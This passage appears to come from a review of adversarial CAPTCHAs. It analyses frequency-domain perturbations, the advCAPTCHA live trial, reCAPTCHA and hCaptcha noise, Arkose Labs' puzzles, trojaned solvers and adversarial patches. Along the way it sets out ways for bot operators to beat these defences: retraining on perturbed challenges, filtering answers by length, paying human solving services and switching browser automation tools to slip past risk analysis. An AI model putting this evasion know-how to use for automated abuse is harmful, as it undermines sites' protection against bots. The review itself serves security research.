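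1. Compute all the coefficients with a fast Fourier transform.
2. Use the substitute model's gradient to estimate how strongly each coefficient affects the score of the correct label.
3. Rule out the low frequencies with a mask, because people need them to recognise the digit.
4. Among the remaining coefficients, find the one that can lower the correct label's score the most, and change it together with its neighbours.
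5. Turn the coefficients back into an image. If the substitute still reads it correctly, start again.

The other three methods have frequency versions built the same way. In *A Survey on Adversarial Perturbations and Attacks on CAPTCHAs*, Alsuhibany (2023) credits Shi and colleagues as the first to perturb CAPTCHAs in the frequency domain.

A change to one coefficient affects the whole image. If the maker adds Δ to X[u, v], and also to its mirror image so that the pixels remain real numbers, every pixel changes by

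(2Δ/N²) · cos(2π(um + vn)/N)

Shi and colleagues argue that such a global change is harder to remove than a local one. This makes sense for a median filter, which removes pixels that differ from their surroundings. A wave changes the surroundings too, so no single pixel stands out.

The argument is weaker for thresholding. If the waves change a pure black or white pixel by less than 0.5, thresholding still restores it. But pixels along the edge of a stroke are often grey, and a small change can push them over the cut-off. The waves can also add up to more than 0.5 in some places. Shi and colleagues report that their perturbation changes the shape and edges of the digits, which filters and thresholding cannot repair.

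Smoothing also weakens fine waves directly. Averaging each pixel with its two neighbours along a row reduces a wave that repeats every two pixels to a third of its height, but a wave that repeats every eight pixels keeps 80% of its height. How much this helps a solver depends on which frequencies the maker changes, but Shi and colleagues describe the central 8×8 block of coefficients as the high frequencies in one experiment and the low frequencies in another. On a 28×28 digit, the method could change either 8% or 92% of the coefficients, depending on which description is right.

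### Filters, other solvers and people

Shi and colleagues computed frequency perturbations on each of three substitute networks and tested them on all five text solvers. The ranges below cover the four methods and three substitute networks, with the best filter for each combination.

| Solver | Clean challenges | Perturbed, no clean-up | Perturbed, best filter plus thresholding |
|---|---|---|---|
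| Support vector machine | 87.51% | 0% | 0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 83.81% | 0% | 0% |
| LeNet | 95.87% | 0–0.01% | 3.50–11.66% |
| MaxoutNet | 95.29% | 0% | 28.66–38.52% |
| NetInNet | 96.45% | 0% | 19.42–28.88% |

For LeNet, this is a large improvement on ordinary L∞ perturbations, where the best clean-up restored 94.15%. But MaxoutNet still solves more than a quarter of the challenges in every case, without any training on perturbed digits. Smoothing and thresholding are enough to break the scheme by any limit in the literature.

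Light smoothing worked best, which fits the arithmetic of waves. Gaussian blur, however, never got a network above 0.64%, although it had restored 73.51% against ordinary L∞ perturbations, and Shi and colleagues do not explain the difference. Some of the low figures have nothing to do with the perturbation. The minimum filter gives each pixel the value of its darkest neighbour, which thins white strokes, and it did badly against ordinary perturbations too. The results for two sharpening filters look like a copying error, because they match to the second decimal for every network, although the same filters gave 78.28% and 2.77% in the earlier test of L2 perturbations.

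In the journal version, Shi and colleagues added two operations that thicken strokes or close gaps in them, and found that these removed more of the perturbation than the nine filters did. They did not combine filters, reasoning that each one also destroys detail.

The perturbations transferred almost perfectly between solvers before clean-up. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the large size of the perturbations and to all five solvers having learned from the same MNIST digits. The nearest-neighbour solver, which compares a digit with stored examples instead of using a neural network, also dropped to 0%, so the noise may act partly as ordinary heavy distortion. Testing random frequency changes of the same size would have settled this, but Shi and colleagues did not do so.

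People coped well with the distortion. On a test website, 125 volunteers, mostly aged 16 to 30, each solved ten clean text challenges and then ten perturbed ones.

| Challenge | People's success rate, clean | People's success rate, perturbed | Average time, clean | Average time, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four digits | 92.8% | 88.0% | 8.6 s | 8.6 s |
| Six digits | 87.2% | 82.2% | 9.7 s | 10.2 s |

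Success rates for both lengths stay above the 75% that Osadchy and colleagues require. Everyone solved the clean challenges first, and that practice slightly favours the perturbed ones. Two-thirds of the volunteers found the two kinds equally difficult.

Shi and colleagues also perturbed photographs, but in the pixels, because a solver cannot threshold a photograph without ruining it. Filters generally helped solvers little, but the perturbations transferred less reliably to other networks. With L2 perturbations computed on GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 still classified 26.2% of the photographs correctly, and 33.1% after smoothing, compared with 63.8% of clean ones. People chose the matching picture from ten about 80% of the time, with or without perturbation. As in the DeepCAPTCHA tests, the solvers chose among all 1,000 classes rather than the ten pictures.

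### A solver trained on the perturbed digits

In all these tests, the solver only cleaned its input, but Shi and colleagues also tested three ways of changing the solver itself. The CAPTCHA maker computed frequency perturbations on MaxoutNet, and the solver's operator used LeNet with thresholding.

The first was defensive distillation, in which a network learns from another network's softened probabilities instead of from plain labels. This mainly hides the gradient from an attacker, so it does little against a CAPTCHA maker, who computes the gradient on a substitute network. The second was thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros to make the network behave less linearly. With ten levels, 0.57 becomes 1111100000. The third was ensemble adversarial training, in which LeNet learned from correctly labelled digits that the operator had perturbed using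 several other networks.

| Change to LeNet | Clean challenges | Perturbed challenges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.87% | 0% |
| Defensive distillation | 94.36% | 4.96–6.77% |
| Thermometer encoding | 92.39% | 7.68–12.19% |
| Adversarial training without MaxoutNet examples | 96.95% | 21.26–28.40% |
| Adversarial training with MaxoutNet examples | 97.12% | 39.35–48.61% |

Adversarial training raises the success rate from zero to between 21% and 49%, and also slightly improves LeNet's accuracy on clean digits. Shi and colleagues still conclude that their CAPTCHAs are resilient to state-of-the-art defences, comparing these figures with the 95.87% success rate on clean challenges. But a site needs the solver to fail almost every time.

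Shi and colleagues also argue that an operator would not know which method and substitute model the maker uses, and so would train on the wrong perturbations. The experiment partly supports this, since leaving out MaxoutNet lowered the solver's success rate by 13 to 20 percentage points. But the remaining 21% is still far too high. Shi and colleagues published their code, trained models and data, so an operator facing aCAPTCHA would not have to guess the method. They did not test an operator who collects challenges from the site and has people label them, which requires no knowledge of the method.

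Longer strings would lower the solver's success rate, but not enough to stop it. On the frequency version of JSMA, the version the volunteers saw, the retrained solver's results correspond to reading 73% or 83.5% of digits correctly, depending on whether it trained on MaxoutNet examples. People's results correspond to about 96.8%. If errors are independent, strings could have up to eight digits before people's success rate fell below 75%. At that length, the solver would still pass 8% or 24% of challenges.

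Shi and colleagues did not retrain any of the photograph solvers, because training on ImageNet takes a lot of computing power. Two internet companies said they intended to adopt aCAPTCHA. In 2020, some of the same researchers put adversarial text CAPTCHAs on a live website.

### People and software under two kinds of noise

Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2019) began *A blessing in disguise* by comparing how noise affects people and software. They added either random Gaussian noise or fast-gradient-sign perturbations to images of single characters, at eight strengths. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, 77 people each read 450 of the images, and an OCR program read them too.

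As random noise increased, people's accuracy fell steadily, but the program's accuracy hardly changed. Increasing adversarial perturbations steadily lowered the program's accuracy and hardly affected people's. Random noise is therefore the wrong choice for a CAPTCHA.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the two kinds of noise differ in size at the same level. Each level adds five rounds of noise. A round of random noise has a variance of 0.01, and a round of the fast gradient sign method moves each pixel by 0.02. After k levels, the random noise has a standard deviation of √(0.05k), ignoring the limits of the brightness range, while the adversarial noise has moved each pixel by at most 0.1k. At the first level, these values are 0.22 and 0.1. They are equal only at level five, so people had an easier task with the adversarial images on the lower levels. The difference in size can't explain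 the program's results, because the program did worse with the smaller noise.

Zhang and colleagues then thresholded the perturbed images, and the program's accuracy became almost the same at every level.

### Computing the perturbation through the clean-up

They solved this by treating the clean-up as part of the network they wanted to fool. The maker runs the image through the same filter and threshold that a solver would use, and computes the perturbation for the whole chain. Shi and colleagues had rejected this approach, stating that a perturbation strong enough to survive both filtering and thresholding would make text unreadable for people.

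The recogniser reads the whole string at once. A convolutional network extracts features from the image, and a recurrent network turns them into a sequence of twelve characters or blanks. A final step merges repeated characters and drops the blanks, so that "77-K--RRR-22" becomes "7KR2". The maker assigns a wrong target character to each true one and minimises

d(x, x′) + λ · Σᵢ max(0, bestᵢ − targetᵢ)

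Here d(x, x′) is the L2 distance between the clean and perturbed images. At position i, targetᵢ is the score of the wrong character the maker wants, and bestᵢ is the highest score of any other character. If the true character K scores highest at 9 and the target M scores 4, the penalty is 5, and it falls to zero once M scores highest. The weight λ sets how much distortion the maker accepts in exchange for errors. Zhang and colleagues attack all four characters, although one wrong character is enough to make the solver fail. This takes more distortion but lowers the solver's success rate further.

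To make the perturbation transfer, they average the scores of four substitute recognisers with different convolutional networks and compute one perturbation against all four. They call this "ensemble adversarial training", although they don't train a solver on perturbed images.

Gaussian filtering fits easily into the chain because it has a useful gradient. Thresholding doesn't, since a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the output exactly the same. When computing the gradient, Zhang and colleagues therefore replace the threshold with a smooth curve,

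s(v) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(v − τ)/ω))

where v is the pixel's brightness, τ = 0.8 is the cut-off and ω = 0.05 sets how sharply the curve rises. Its slope is 5 at the cut-off, 0.35 at pure white and about 0.000002 at pure black. The optimisation can therefore darken light pixels but gets almost no signal from black ones.

This may explain why their text stayed readable despite Shi and colleagues' prediction. With a cut-off of 0.8, a white pixel turns black after losing just over 0.2 of its brightness. On MNIST digits with a cut-off of 0.5, it would have to lose 0.5.

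Zhang and colleagues tested the method on four-character challenges with three levels of ordinary distortion. The solver had trained on 20,000 images and cleaned every challenge with a Gaussian filter and a threshold. It attempted 500 challenges in each setting, and its results were compared with those of 164 people.

| Text | Reader | No perturbation | Substitute reads characters separately | Clean-up ignored | Full method |
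|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Solver | 100% | 95.6% | 68.4% | 0% |
| Easy | People | 99% | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| Medium | Solver | 91% | 88% | 58% | 0% |
| Medium | People | 73% | 51% | 67% | 65% |
| Hard | Solver | 81% | 83% | 45% | 4% |
| Hard | People | 56% | 36% | 51% | 49% |

On easy text, the perturbation cuts the solver's pass rate from 100% to zero and lowers people's by only five percentage points. Extra distortion doesn't help, since people already pass less than 75% of the time on medium text, even without the perturbation. On hard text, the solver still passes 4% of the time against the full method.

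The column in which the substitute reads characters separately shows that a maker can lose almost all the protection when the substitute has a different structure from the solver. From the description, the maker appears to have computed these perturbations on a model with four separate recognisers, one per character, and tested them on the solver that reads the whole string. They barely affected the solver, and they made medium and hard text more difficult for people than the full method did.

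Zhang and colleagues' own test of transfer was milder. They computed perturbations on three recognisers together and tried them on a fourth, which passed 3% of challenges. It had passed between 7% and 23% when the perturbations came from a single recogniser, so using several clearly helps. But the fourth recogniser differed from the other three only in its convolutional network and had learned from the same data. The test also used only 100 images, so the true rate behind the 3% result could be anywhere from under 1% to more than 8%.

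The main test used the clean-up that the maker had planned for. Zhang and colleagues mention no separate cut-off for the solver, which presumably also used 0.8. Lowering the solver's cut-off to 0.5 would restore a white pixel that the maker had darkened to 0.75. Zhang and colleagues did not test other cut-offs in this version. The journal version, *Robust CAPTCHAs Towards Malicious OCR* (2021), adds a component called "expectation". The name suggests the standard technique of averaging the gradient over many random variations of the image, which would make the perturbation less dependent on one exact clean-up.

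The solver in Zhang and colleagues' 2019 paper never trained on perturbed text, so its 0% is comparable to LeNet's 0% in Shi and colleagues' experiment before adversarial training, when LeNet had also only cleaned its input. Zhang and colleagues expected future solvers to adopt defences against adversarial examples, but did not test such solvers.

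## 2020: Adversarial text CAPTCHAs on a live website

In all earlier tests of adversarial CAPTCHAs, researchers chose the solvers. A live website can't inspect the solvers it faces, and their operators can change them at any time. *Text Captcha Is Dead?* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2020) reports a nine-month trial of adversarial text under these conditions, on an online platform with nearly a billion users. Shi, Ji and colleagues criticise earlier schemes for requiring knowledge of the solver or failing to adapt as solvers change, and they designed advCAPTCHA to learn from the bots that visit the site.

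### A substitute model that reads whole strings

advCAPTCHA computes its perturbations on a substitute model that reads the whole string at once. Zhang and colleagues had found that perturbations computed on a substitute that read characters separately barely affected a solver that read whole strings.

Like Zhang and colleagues' recogniser, such a model gives each narrow vertical slice of the image a probability for every character and for a blank. Because it then merges repeats and drops blanks, several sequences give the same string. With three slices, five sequences give "7K": 77K, 7KK, 7-K, -7K and 7K-. The usual loss for such networks, connectionist temporal classification, adds up the probabilities of all of them:

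J(θ, x, y) = −log Σ P(s | x, θ)

where y is the correct string and the sum runs over every sequence s that reduces to y. The loss is small when the network gives the correct string a high probability by any route.

Suppose the network outputs these probabilities for a challenge that shows "7K":

| Slice | 7 | K | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

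The probabilities of the five sequences add up to 0.864, which gives a loss of 0.15. If a perturbation affects only the third slice, lowering the probability of K to 0.1 and raising that of the blank to 0.9, the probability of "7K" falls to 0.336 and the loss rises to 1.09. The network's most probable output is now "7", at 0.594, so it drops the K rather than mistaking it for another character.

The CAPTCHA maker looks for a perturbation that raises this loss, but uses a mask to keep the noise off the characters. With δ for the noise and m for the mask, which is 0 on the characters and 1 elsewhere, the task is to

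maximise J(θ, x + m·δ, y) with every pixel of δ between −ε and ε

The mask keeps the text readable for people because the strokes keep their shape and colour. It also leaves the strokes intact for any solver that can separate them from the background, which thresholding does whenever the noise is clearly paler than the text. To survive thresholding, some of the noise has to be about as dark as the characters, so that it looks like extra strokes. aCAPTCHA instead changed the shape and edges of the digits themselves.

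### Bots' answers as a view of the hidden solver

In the laboratory, someone trying to fool a hidden model can often query it by giving it an image and observing the answer. A CAPTCHA maker can't normally query a bot's solver this way, but each answer the bot submits shows the maker the solver's output for a CAPTCHA image.

advCAPTCHA relies on a risk analysis system that the platform already had. This system flags visitors who look like bots, and the site serves them perturbed challenges and records what they type. Wrong answers are the most useful, because they reveal how the hidden solver misreads. Say the challenge shows "7KR2" and the bot types "7R2". The maker then trains the substitute to read "7R2" in that same image. In its simplest form, this fine-tuning changes the substitute's parameters θ to minimise

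Σᵢ J(θ, x′ᵢ, aᵢ)

where x′ᵢ is the i-th perturbed challenge and aᵢ is the bot's answer to it. Unlike adversarial training, this is meant to make the network read badly, in the same way as the bots. New perturbations computed on this network should then transfer better to the solvers it imitates.

The CAPTCHA maker learns much less per query than researchers usually do in the laboratory. It receives only the final string, without the probabilities behind it, and it can't send the same bot thousands of slightly different versions of one image. It also receives answers from different operators' solvers mixed together, and some of the visitors flagged as bots are people.

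Bot operators could exploit the method by submitting misleading answers, so that the CAPTCHA maker trains the substitute model on mistakes their solver doesn't make. Each false answer fails a challenge, but a bot that already fails most challenges loses little, since it can alter only its low-confidence answers.

### Nine months of live results

The bots' success rate fell at each step:

| Challenges served | Bots' success rate | Average attempts per success |
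|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 76% | 1.3 |
| Best perturbation setting | 36% | 2.8 |
| Substitute trained on mixed CAPTCHA schemes | 17% | 5.9 |
| Substitute fine-tuned on bots' answers | 12% | 8.3 |

The best perturbation setting that Shi, Ji and colleagues tried roughly halved the bots' success rate, a much weaker result than Zhang and colleagues' main laboratory test suggested. On the live site, the substitute model always differed from the solver in ways the CAPTCHA's maker didn't know.

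Training the substitute on several CAPTCHA schemes halved the rate again. This step is the most instructive because only the substitute's training data changed. A likely explanation is that bot operators also train on several schemes, since a solver that works on many websites is worth more. A substitute trained on only one site's CAPTCHAs may rely on details of that site's fonts and backgrounds that the bots' solvers ignore.

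Fine-tuning on bots' answers was the most original part of the system but brought the smallest improvement, from 17% to 12%. It may still matter more in the long run because it offers a way to keep up with solvers as they change.

People passed 85.5% of the perturbed challenges and 89.8% of the ordinary ones, so they stayed above the 75% minimum set by Osadchy and colleagues. The perturbation widened the gap between people and programs from about 14 percentage points to more than 73. However, programs still passed 12% of the perturbed challenges, eight times the 1.5% that Osadchy and colleagues allow, so the scheme is broken by their standard.

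The gap also makes repeated challenges far more useful. If a site requires correct answers to two adversarial challenges in a row and the results are independent, bots pass 1.4% of the time and people pass 73%. With two ordinary challenges, bots pass 58% of the time and people pass 81%.

If people passed at the usual 85.5%, the final success rate of 12% also means that at most 14% of the flagged visitors were people (0.12 / 0.855 ≈ 0.14). That limit includes workers at human solving services, whom bot operators pay to read challenges and whom a perturbation isn't designed to stop. In *An Object Detection based Solver for Google's Image reCAPTCHA v2*, Hossen, Tu and colleagues (2021) sent 500 reCAPTCHA challenges to each of five such services, which solved between 67% and 98.2% of them and took 73 to 131 seconds on average. If adversarial text became common, bot operators could switch to these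 services, at a higher price and with longer waits.

### Retraining the solver offline

The live figures measure how well bots did against the perturbations, but the CAPTCHA's maker did not control the bots or how their operators responded. Shi, Ji and colleagues therefore ran a separate offline test with their own solver to find out what a determined operator could achieve.

That solver at first passed 7% of the perturbed challenges. After training on 100,000 of them with correct labels, it passed 43%. The maker then updated its perturbations, and the solver's success rate fell to 13%. Shi, Ji and colleagues continued the exchange for five more rounds and also ran a test with five solvers.

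The jump from 7% to 43% means that the original perturbation lost much of its value once the solver had trained on 100,000 examples. The retrained solver still fell short of the 76% that live bots reached on ordinary text, though the two figures come from different solvers and are only roughly comparable. The perturbation may have permanently hidden some information, or 100,000 examples may have been too few. Training on more examples could show which explanation is right.

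The maker's update also only partly restored the CAPTCHA's protection, leaving the solver with nearly twice its original success rate. Because the update came after the retraining, a real site would have faced a solver with a 43% success rate until it noticed the change and responded. Who benefits from such an exchange depends on how fast each side can move and how many resources each round takes.

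A solver's operator doesn't have to buy all 100,000 labels. Whenever the site accepts an answer, the operator can store the image with that answer as a confirmed label. At a success rate of 7%, about 1.4 million attempts would yield 100,000 labels. They would be biased towards challenges that the solver could already read, so training on them would improve the solver less than training on a random sample. The operator could also pay people to label challenges that the solver fails.

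A test with several solvers is closer to conditions on a live site than a test with one. The maker has to compute a perturbation before it knows which solver will receive the image. If solvers have learned from different data, a substitute that imitates one of them may predict another poorly. The maker trains the substitute on everyone's answers together, so the operators that send the most traffic influence it most, and a small operator with an unusual solver might hardly affect it.

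### Telling bots by their mistakes

A wrong answer can also help the site decide whether a visitor is a bot. On the live site, Shi, Ji and colleagues found that 76% of attackers gave answers of the wrong length, compared with 2% of users.

The "7K" example suggests why. A person who misreads a challenge usually confuses one character with another, such as O with 0, but still types the right number of characters. A whole-string reader has to work out the number of characters from the slices, so a perturbation can shorten its answer by turning a character into a blank, or lengthen it by making a patch of background look like a character.

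How strongly a wrong-length answer suggests a bot depends on how common bots are. If one visitor in ten is a bot, 81% of visitors who give a wrong-length answer are bots. If one in a hundred is, the share falls to 28%, because the 2% of people who make this mistake then outnumber the bots. A wrong length is therefore useful alongside other evidence but too weak to justify a ban by itself.

If all of a site's challenges have the same length, the solver's operator can also easily suppress the perturbation's effect by making the solver consider only answers of that length. In the example, "7" is the most likely reading of the perturbed image, but "7K" is the only two-character reading with any probability. A solver restricted to two-character answers therefore gets the right answer despite the perturbation. The site could prevent this by varying the length of the strings.

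The operator could also request a new challenge whenever the solver's reading is too long or too short. If the 76% applies to all answers to the final version, where bots passed 12% of the time, then 24% of the solver's readings have the right length, and half of those are correct. By submitting only readings of the right length, the bot would raise its apparent success rate from 12% to 50%. It would still have to request about eight challenges per success, but the maker would see far fewer wrong answers to learn from. A site can respond by limiting how many new challenges a visitor may request.

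In *Superman Powered by Kryptonite*, presented at the Black Hat security conference in 2020, Ying, Luo and colleagues proposed a way to make bots' mistakes much easier to notice. The maker releases a CAPTCHA solver with a trojan, a hidden reaction trained into it. The solver reads normal challenges correctly, but answers "D3G6" whenever a certain small pattern appears in the image, whatever the text is. In the slides, it returns D3G6 for four challenges that show NRGC, 3VGE, FXKC and 6BA6.

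A person reading "NRGC" has no reason to type "D3G6", and typing four random letters and digits would produce it only once in about 1.7 million tries. The preset answer is therefore far better evidence of a solver than an answer of the wrong length, but it works only against operators who use the maker's trojaned solver. Operators can avoid it by training a solver from scratch, and those who download one can retrain it, which may weaken the trojan.

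Ying and colleagues also designed perturbations for solvers that the maker hasn't tampered with. These need no access to a solver's gradient, only to its output probabilities. The maker adds small random changes u₁ to uₙ to a challenge, filters each version, and estimates the gradient as

g ≈ (1/(nσ)) · Σᵢ P(y | filter(x + σuᵢ)) · uᵢ

where σ is the size of the changes. Changes that leave the solver confident in the answer y count more in the sum, so moving the image against g lowers its confidence. Because the solver sees only filtered images, the result should withstand the filter, as in Zhang and colleagues' method. To judge whether a perturbation would transfer to an unknown solver, they looked at how many of the four characters it made the substitute misread.

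Black Hat's abstract of the talk (2020) contains a more ambitious promise to "reprogram" the bots' tools to perform tasks for the website. The slides contain no results from live traffic for any of these ideas.

### Why test visitors whom the site already suspects?

advCAPTCHA learns from visitors that another system has already flagged as likely bots. This seems circular, since a site that can recognise bots could simply block them, and one that can't recognise them has nothing to learn from.

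Shi, Ji and colleagues reply that risk analysis can suggest that a user is a bot but cannot prove it. Blocking every flagged user would shut out some real customers, whereas a CAPTCHA gives them a way through, which is a good reason to use one. At the final success rates, a CAPTCHA stops 88% of flagged bots and lets 85.5% of wrongly flagged people continue, while blocking stops everyone who is flagged. For a shop, losing a customer may well cost more than letting in a bot.

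The reply is less convincing about learning. The site collects answers only from bots that look suspicious, so the substitute model learns to imitate the solvers of operators who hide their bots poorly. A careful operator may get past the risk analysis and never see a perturbed challenge. The 12% figure covers only the bots that the system caught and doesn't measure how many it missed.

Hossen and colleagues tested a solver on Google's reCAPTCHA, which uses risk analysis in a similar way, and found that its success depended heavily on the tool controlling the browser. The solver passed 83.25% of 788 challenges with puppeteer-firefox, but only 32% of 100 with Selenium, a better-known tool. In the Selenium test, reCAPTCHA rejected many answers that were probably correct, blocked 12 attempts outright, and showed more of the slower click-based challenges and many noisy images. Hiding the signs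 of Selenium, by changing details such as the browser's name and screen resolution, made no noticeable difference.

The choice of browser tool thus changed the success rate by about 51 percentage points, more than the 40 points that advCAPTCHA gained from its best perturbation setting on ordinary text. The risk analysis clearly recognised Selenium, but the operator could avoid detection just by switching to another tool. A solver's measured success rate on a live site therefore depends on how well it avoids detection as well as how well it reads the text.

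### Did reCAPTCHA and hCaptcha use adversarial noise?

Companies seldom explain how they generate challenges, so outsiders have had to guess from the images. *Google is probably using Adversarial Noise for reCAPTCHA*, a blog post from Lambda, a company that rents out computing power, describes how its author failed three reCAPTCHA challenges and noticed strange noise in the pictures. Clarifai's image-recognition service labelled a noisy picture of a car as "nature" with high confidence.

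Lambda's post also proposes a sensible way to test whether reCAPTCHA's noise is adversarial. A tester would collect 100 clean and 100 noisy images from reCAPTCHA, add random noise to copies of the clean ones, and show all three sets to several networks. Random noise should make the networks less accurate and less confident, while adversarial noise should make them confidently wrong. The post reports no results.

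Hossen and colleagues later carried out part of such a test. They estimated the noise in 1,048 reCAPTCHA images and found 52 that looked extremely noisy and distorted. From these they cut out the 172 squares that a visitor would have to select, and sent them to four commercial image-recognition services. Each service gave between 41 and 74 of the squares labels unrelated to their content, often with a confidence above 90%. The researchers inferred that reCAPTCHA probably mixed adversarial perturbations with random noise, but said they couldn't confirm it.

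The evidence is suggestive at best, because Hossen and colleagues didn't add random noise of the same strength to clean images for comparison, and a square that shows a small piece of a bus can be hard to label even without noise. The services also didn't fail together. In one noisy picture of a fire hydrant, Google's service labelled a square as "pattern" and "art", while Amazon's recognised the hydrant.

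For solvers, the origin of the noise turned out to matter little. Hossen and colleagues' solver uses object detection, which finds and outlines objects in the whole picture. They counted how many of the 203 target objects in the 52 noisy images it could find:

| Solver | Objects found |
|---|---|
| Original training | 114 (56%) |
| Training images also blurred, brightened or given random noise | 149 (73%) |
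| Further training on 500 noisy reCAPTCHA images | 167 (82%) |

Ordinary changes to the training images recovered more of the objects than the 500 collected images did, and they required no knowledge of Google's method. They also raised the number of mislabeled objects from 1 to 13. Hossen and colleagues suspect that the noise followed a simple pattern, which would explain how so few examples could help. If the noise was adversarial, it protected the site much less than advCAPTCHA's perturbations did, at least against this solver.

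hCaptcha, a competitor of reCAPTCHA, shows similar signs. In *Seeing Through the Mask*, Jabary, Kuzhagaliyev and colleagues (2024) collected and labelled 1,600 of its images and tested several recognition models on them. The images that the models got wrong contained visible geometric patterns and what appeared to be a faint perturbation. Jabary and colleagues did not test whether the perturbation was adversarial, and the best model still classified 94.39% of all the images correctly. If errors are independent, that model would get every image right in about 59% of nine-image challenges.

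### A company that says it uses perturbations

Arkose Labs, which sells CAPTCHAs to other companies, openly uses adversarial images. In an undated description of its method, the company says it computes perturbations on several models together, using the fast gradient method and optimisation. In its example puzzle, the visitor looks for the picture of hands that show four fingers in total. The perturbed picture differs from the original by some light discolouration on one hand.

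In Arkose Labs' internal test, machine-learning models solved about 3% of the perturbed puzzles, compared with 8% of the older ones. The drop is modest, since the models already failed on 92% of the older puzzles. Arkose Labs concedes that attackers can collect perturbed images and train on them, and that very small changes may make this easier. It responds by retraining its own models on the perturbed images, computing stronger noise against them, and repeating the process. This can't continue indefinitely because each round makes the images worse for people, but Arkose Labs gives no success rates for people.

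Arkose Labs' *Beyond CAPTCHA* (2024) reports a much larger effect on live traffic. The company took a puzzle that it knew sophisticated bots could solve and made a version with changes that people can't see. It then served both versions to a known automated solver that was attacking a gaming company's account-update page. The solver passed over 92% of the unaltered puzzles and under 1% of the altered ones.

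The comparison is well designed in one respect, because both versions faced the same solver at the same time. A result below 1% would also meet both Bursztein's and Osadchy's limits. But the figures come from Arkose Labs, which sells the product and does not disclose how it altered the images or how many puzzles it served. The test also took place before the solver's operator could retrain it, when the solver was weakest.

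Arkose Labs says it aims to raise the cost of maintaining and updating a solver, a more modest goal than keeping solvers out. That cost depends on how specialised solvers are. Solvers usually learn a single type of puzzle, so a vendor can disable them cheaply by switching to another. *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?* (2025) presents Halligan, a solver that uses a general model of images and language and isn't limited to one type of puzzle. Changing the puzzle costs the operator of such a solver much less, and a 2024 test against one specialised solver is weak evidence of how the altered images would do against a general one.

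## 2020–2021: Patches and synthetic backgrounds for solvers the maker has never seen

Two designs from 2020 and 2021 are meant to fool solvers that the maker knows nothing about, without the feedback from real bots that advCAPTCHA relied on. Both use changes large enough for every visitor to notice, because larger changes tend to carry over better from one network to another.

### Adversarial patches and unrecognisable images

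Hitaj, Hitaj and colleagues (2020), in *Capture the Bot*, built an image-selection scheme called CAPTURE from two older ways of fooling networks.

An adversarial patch is a small picture that makes a network output a particular class wherever someone pastes it. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) photographed a banana on a table, and a network labelled the photo "banana" with 97% confidence. When they placed a printed patch beside the banana, the label changed to "toaster", with 99% confidence.

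Write A(p, x, l, t) for the photograph x after someone has scaled and rotated the patch p by t and pasted it at the position l. With d for the decoy class, the task is to

maximise over p the average of log P(d | A(p, x, l, t))

where the average runs over random photographs, positions, sizes and angles. Because the patch has to work on all of them, it can't depend on the details of any one image, as an ordinary perturbation does. Brown and colleagues suggest that it works because a classifier must give a single label to a picture that may contain several objects. The network therefore learns to respond to the most salient object, and a patch can be more salient to it than anything real.

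The other ingredient is the unrecognisable image, a pattern that means nothing to people but a network confidently labels as an object. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, made such images by simulated evolution, changing images at random and keeping any that beat the best score so far for some class. In the most successful version, a small network computes each pixel's colour from its coordinates, and evolution changes that network instead of the pixels. One change then affects the whole picture and tends to produce stripes, rings or repeated shapes. AlexNet's median confidence in these images was 88.1%, similar to its confidence in real photographs.

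These patterns often contain a few features typical of the class, such as red stitching on white for a baseball. Networks with different designs can learn the same features, which may be why a pattern made for one network can also fool another. But when Nguyen and colleagues evolved images for either AlexNet or GoogLeNet, the other network gave the same label to only 17% to 21% of them, compared with about 0.1% expected by chance.

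Patches don't transfer reliably either. In *ImageNet-Patch*, Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) computed ten patches on three networks together and pasted them onto 5,000 photographs, with each patch covering 5% of the picture.

| Networks | Reported the patch's class | Correct on clean photographs | Correct on patched photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three used to compute the patches | 25.6–61.0% | 56.2–69.7% | 9.4–28.9% |
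| Three others, ordinary training | 1.7–10.6% | 69.6–73.7% | 41.2–54.1% |
| Three others, adversarial training | 0.3–0.5% | 53.5–64.1% | 38.5–49.5% |

Hitaj and colleagues describe both techniques as highly transferable, but these results don't support that for small patches or for images evolved on a single network. CAPTURE achieves transferability by computing on five networks at once and using much larger patches.

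### How the CAPTURE puzzle works

A CAPTURE challenge shows nine pictures and asks the visitor to select all that show a certain object. In one example, which asks for theatre curtains, one picture shows a real curtain and two are unrecognisable images that networks label as theatre curtains. A solver that selects every picture labelled "theatre curtain" also selects those two and fails.

In the version with patches, the visitor looks for flagpoles. The pictures of flagpoles carry patches for "camera" or "hammer", and all the others carry patches for "flagpole". A third version mixes patches with unrecognisable images.

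DeepCAPTCHA never offered the decoy class as an answer, so a solver could ignore it. CAPTURE fixes this weakness by making the decoy class the one the visitor has to find.

The patched version creates a new weakness. If every flagpole carries a patch for something else and every other picture carries a flagpole patch, an operator who knows this can have the solver click on the pictures that the network does not label "flagpole". This solver passes more often when the patches work better. Hitaj and colleagues assume an operator with no knowledge of how the maker generates challenges, a much weaker opponent than the one in von Ahn and colleagues' definition. The maker could fix this by choosing the patch classes at random, but the solver could then look for the true class below the top label. In Pintor and colleagues' test, the three unseen networks with ordinary training still ranked the true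 class among their top five for 63% to 76% of patched photographs.

### Tests on networks and people

Hitaj and colleagues used six networks, including VGG16, ResNet50 and MobileNet. They generated images using five networks and tested them on the sixth, and each network served in turn as the unseen solver. This produced 1,200 unrecognisable images and 1,200 patches.

The unrecognisable images fooled the unseen network about 70% of the time, which is far better than the 17% to 21% for images evolved on one network, but weak for a CAPTCHA. If the results are independent, a solver avoids both traps in a two-trap challenge in up to 0.3² = 9% of cases, and the maker would need four traps to get below the 1.5% limit. Evolution also takes a lot of computing time, though the maker can do it in advance.

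Patches worked better. Hitaj and colleagues pasted them at random positions on 500 photographs, and the unseen networks failed almost every time once a patch was about 60% as wide and high as the picture. They describe this as slightly more than a quarter of the picture, but it is about 36% (0.6²). A patch that large may also simply hide the object, and they report no comparison with a plain square.

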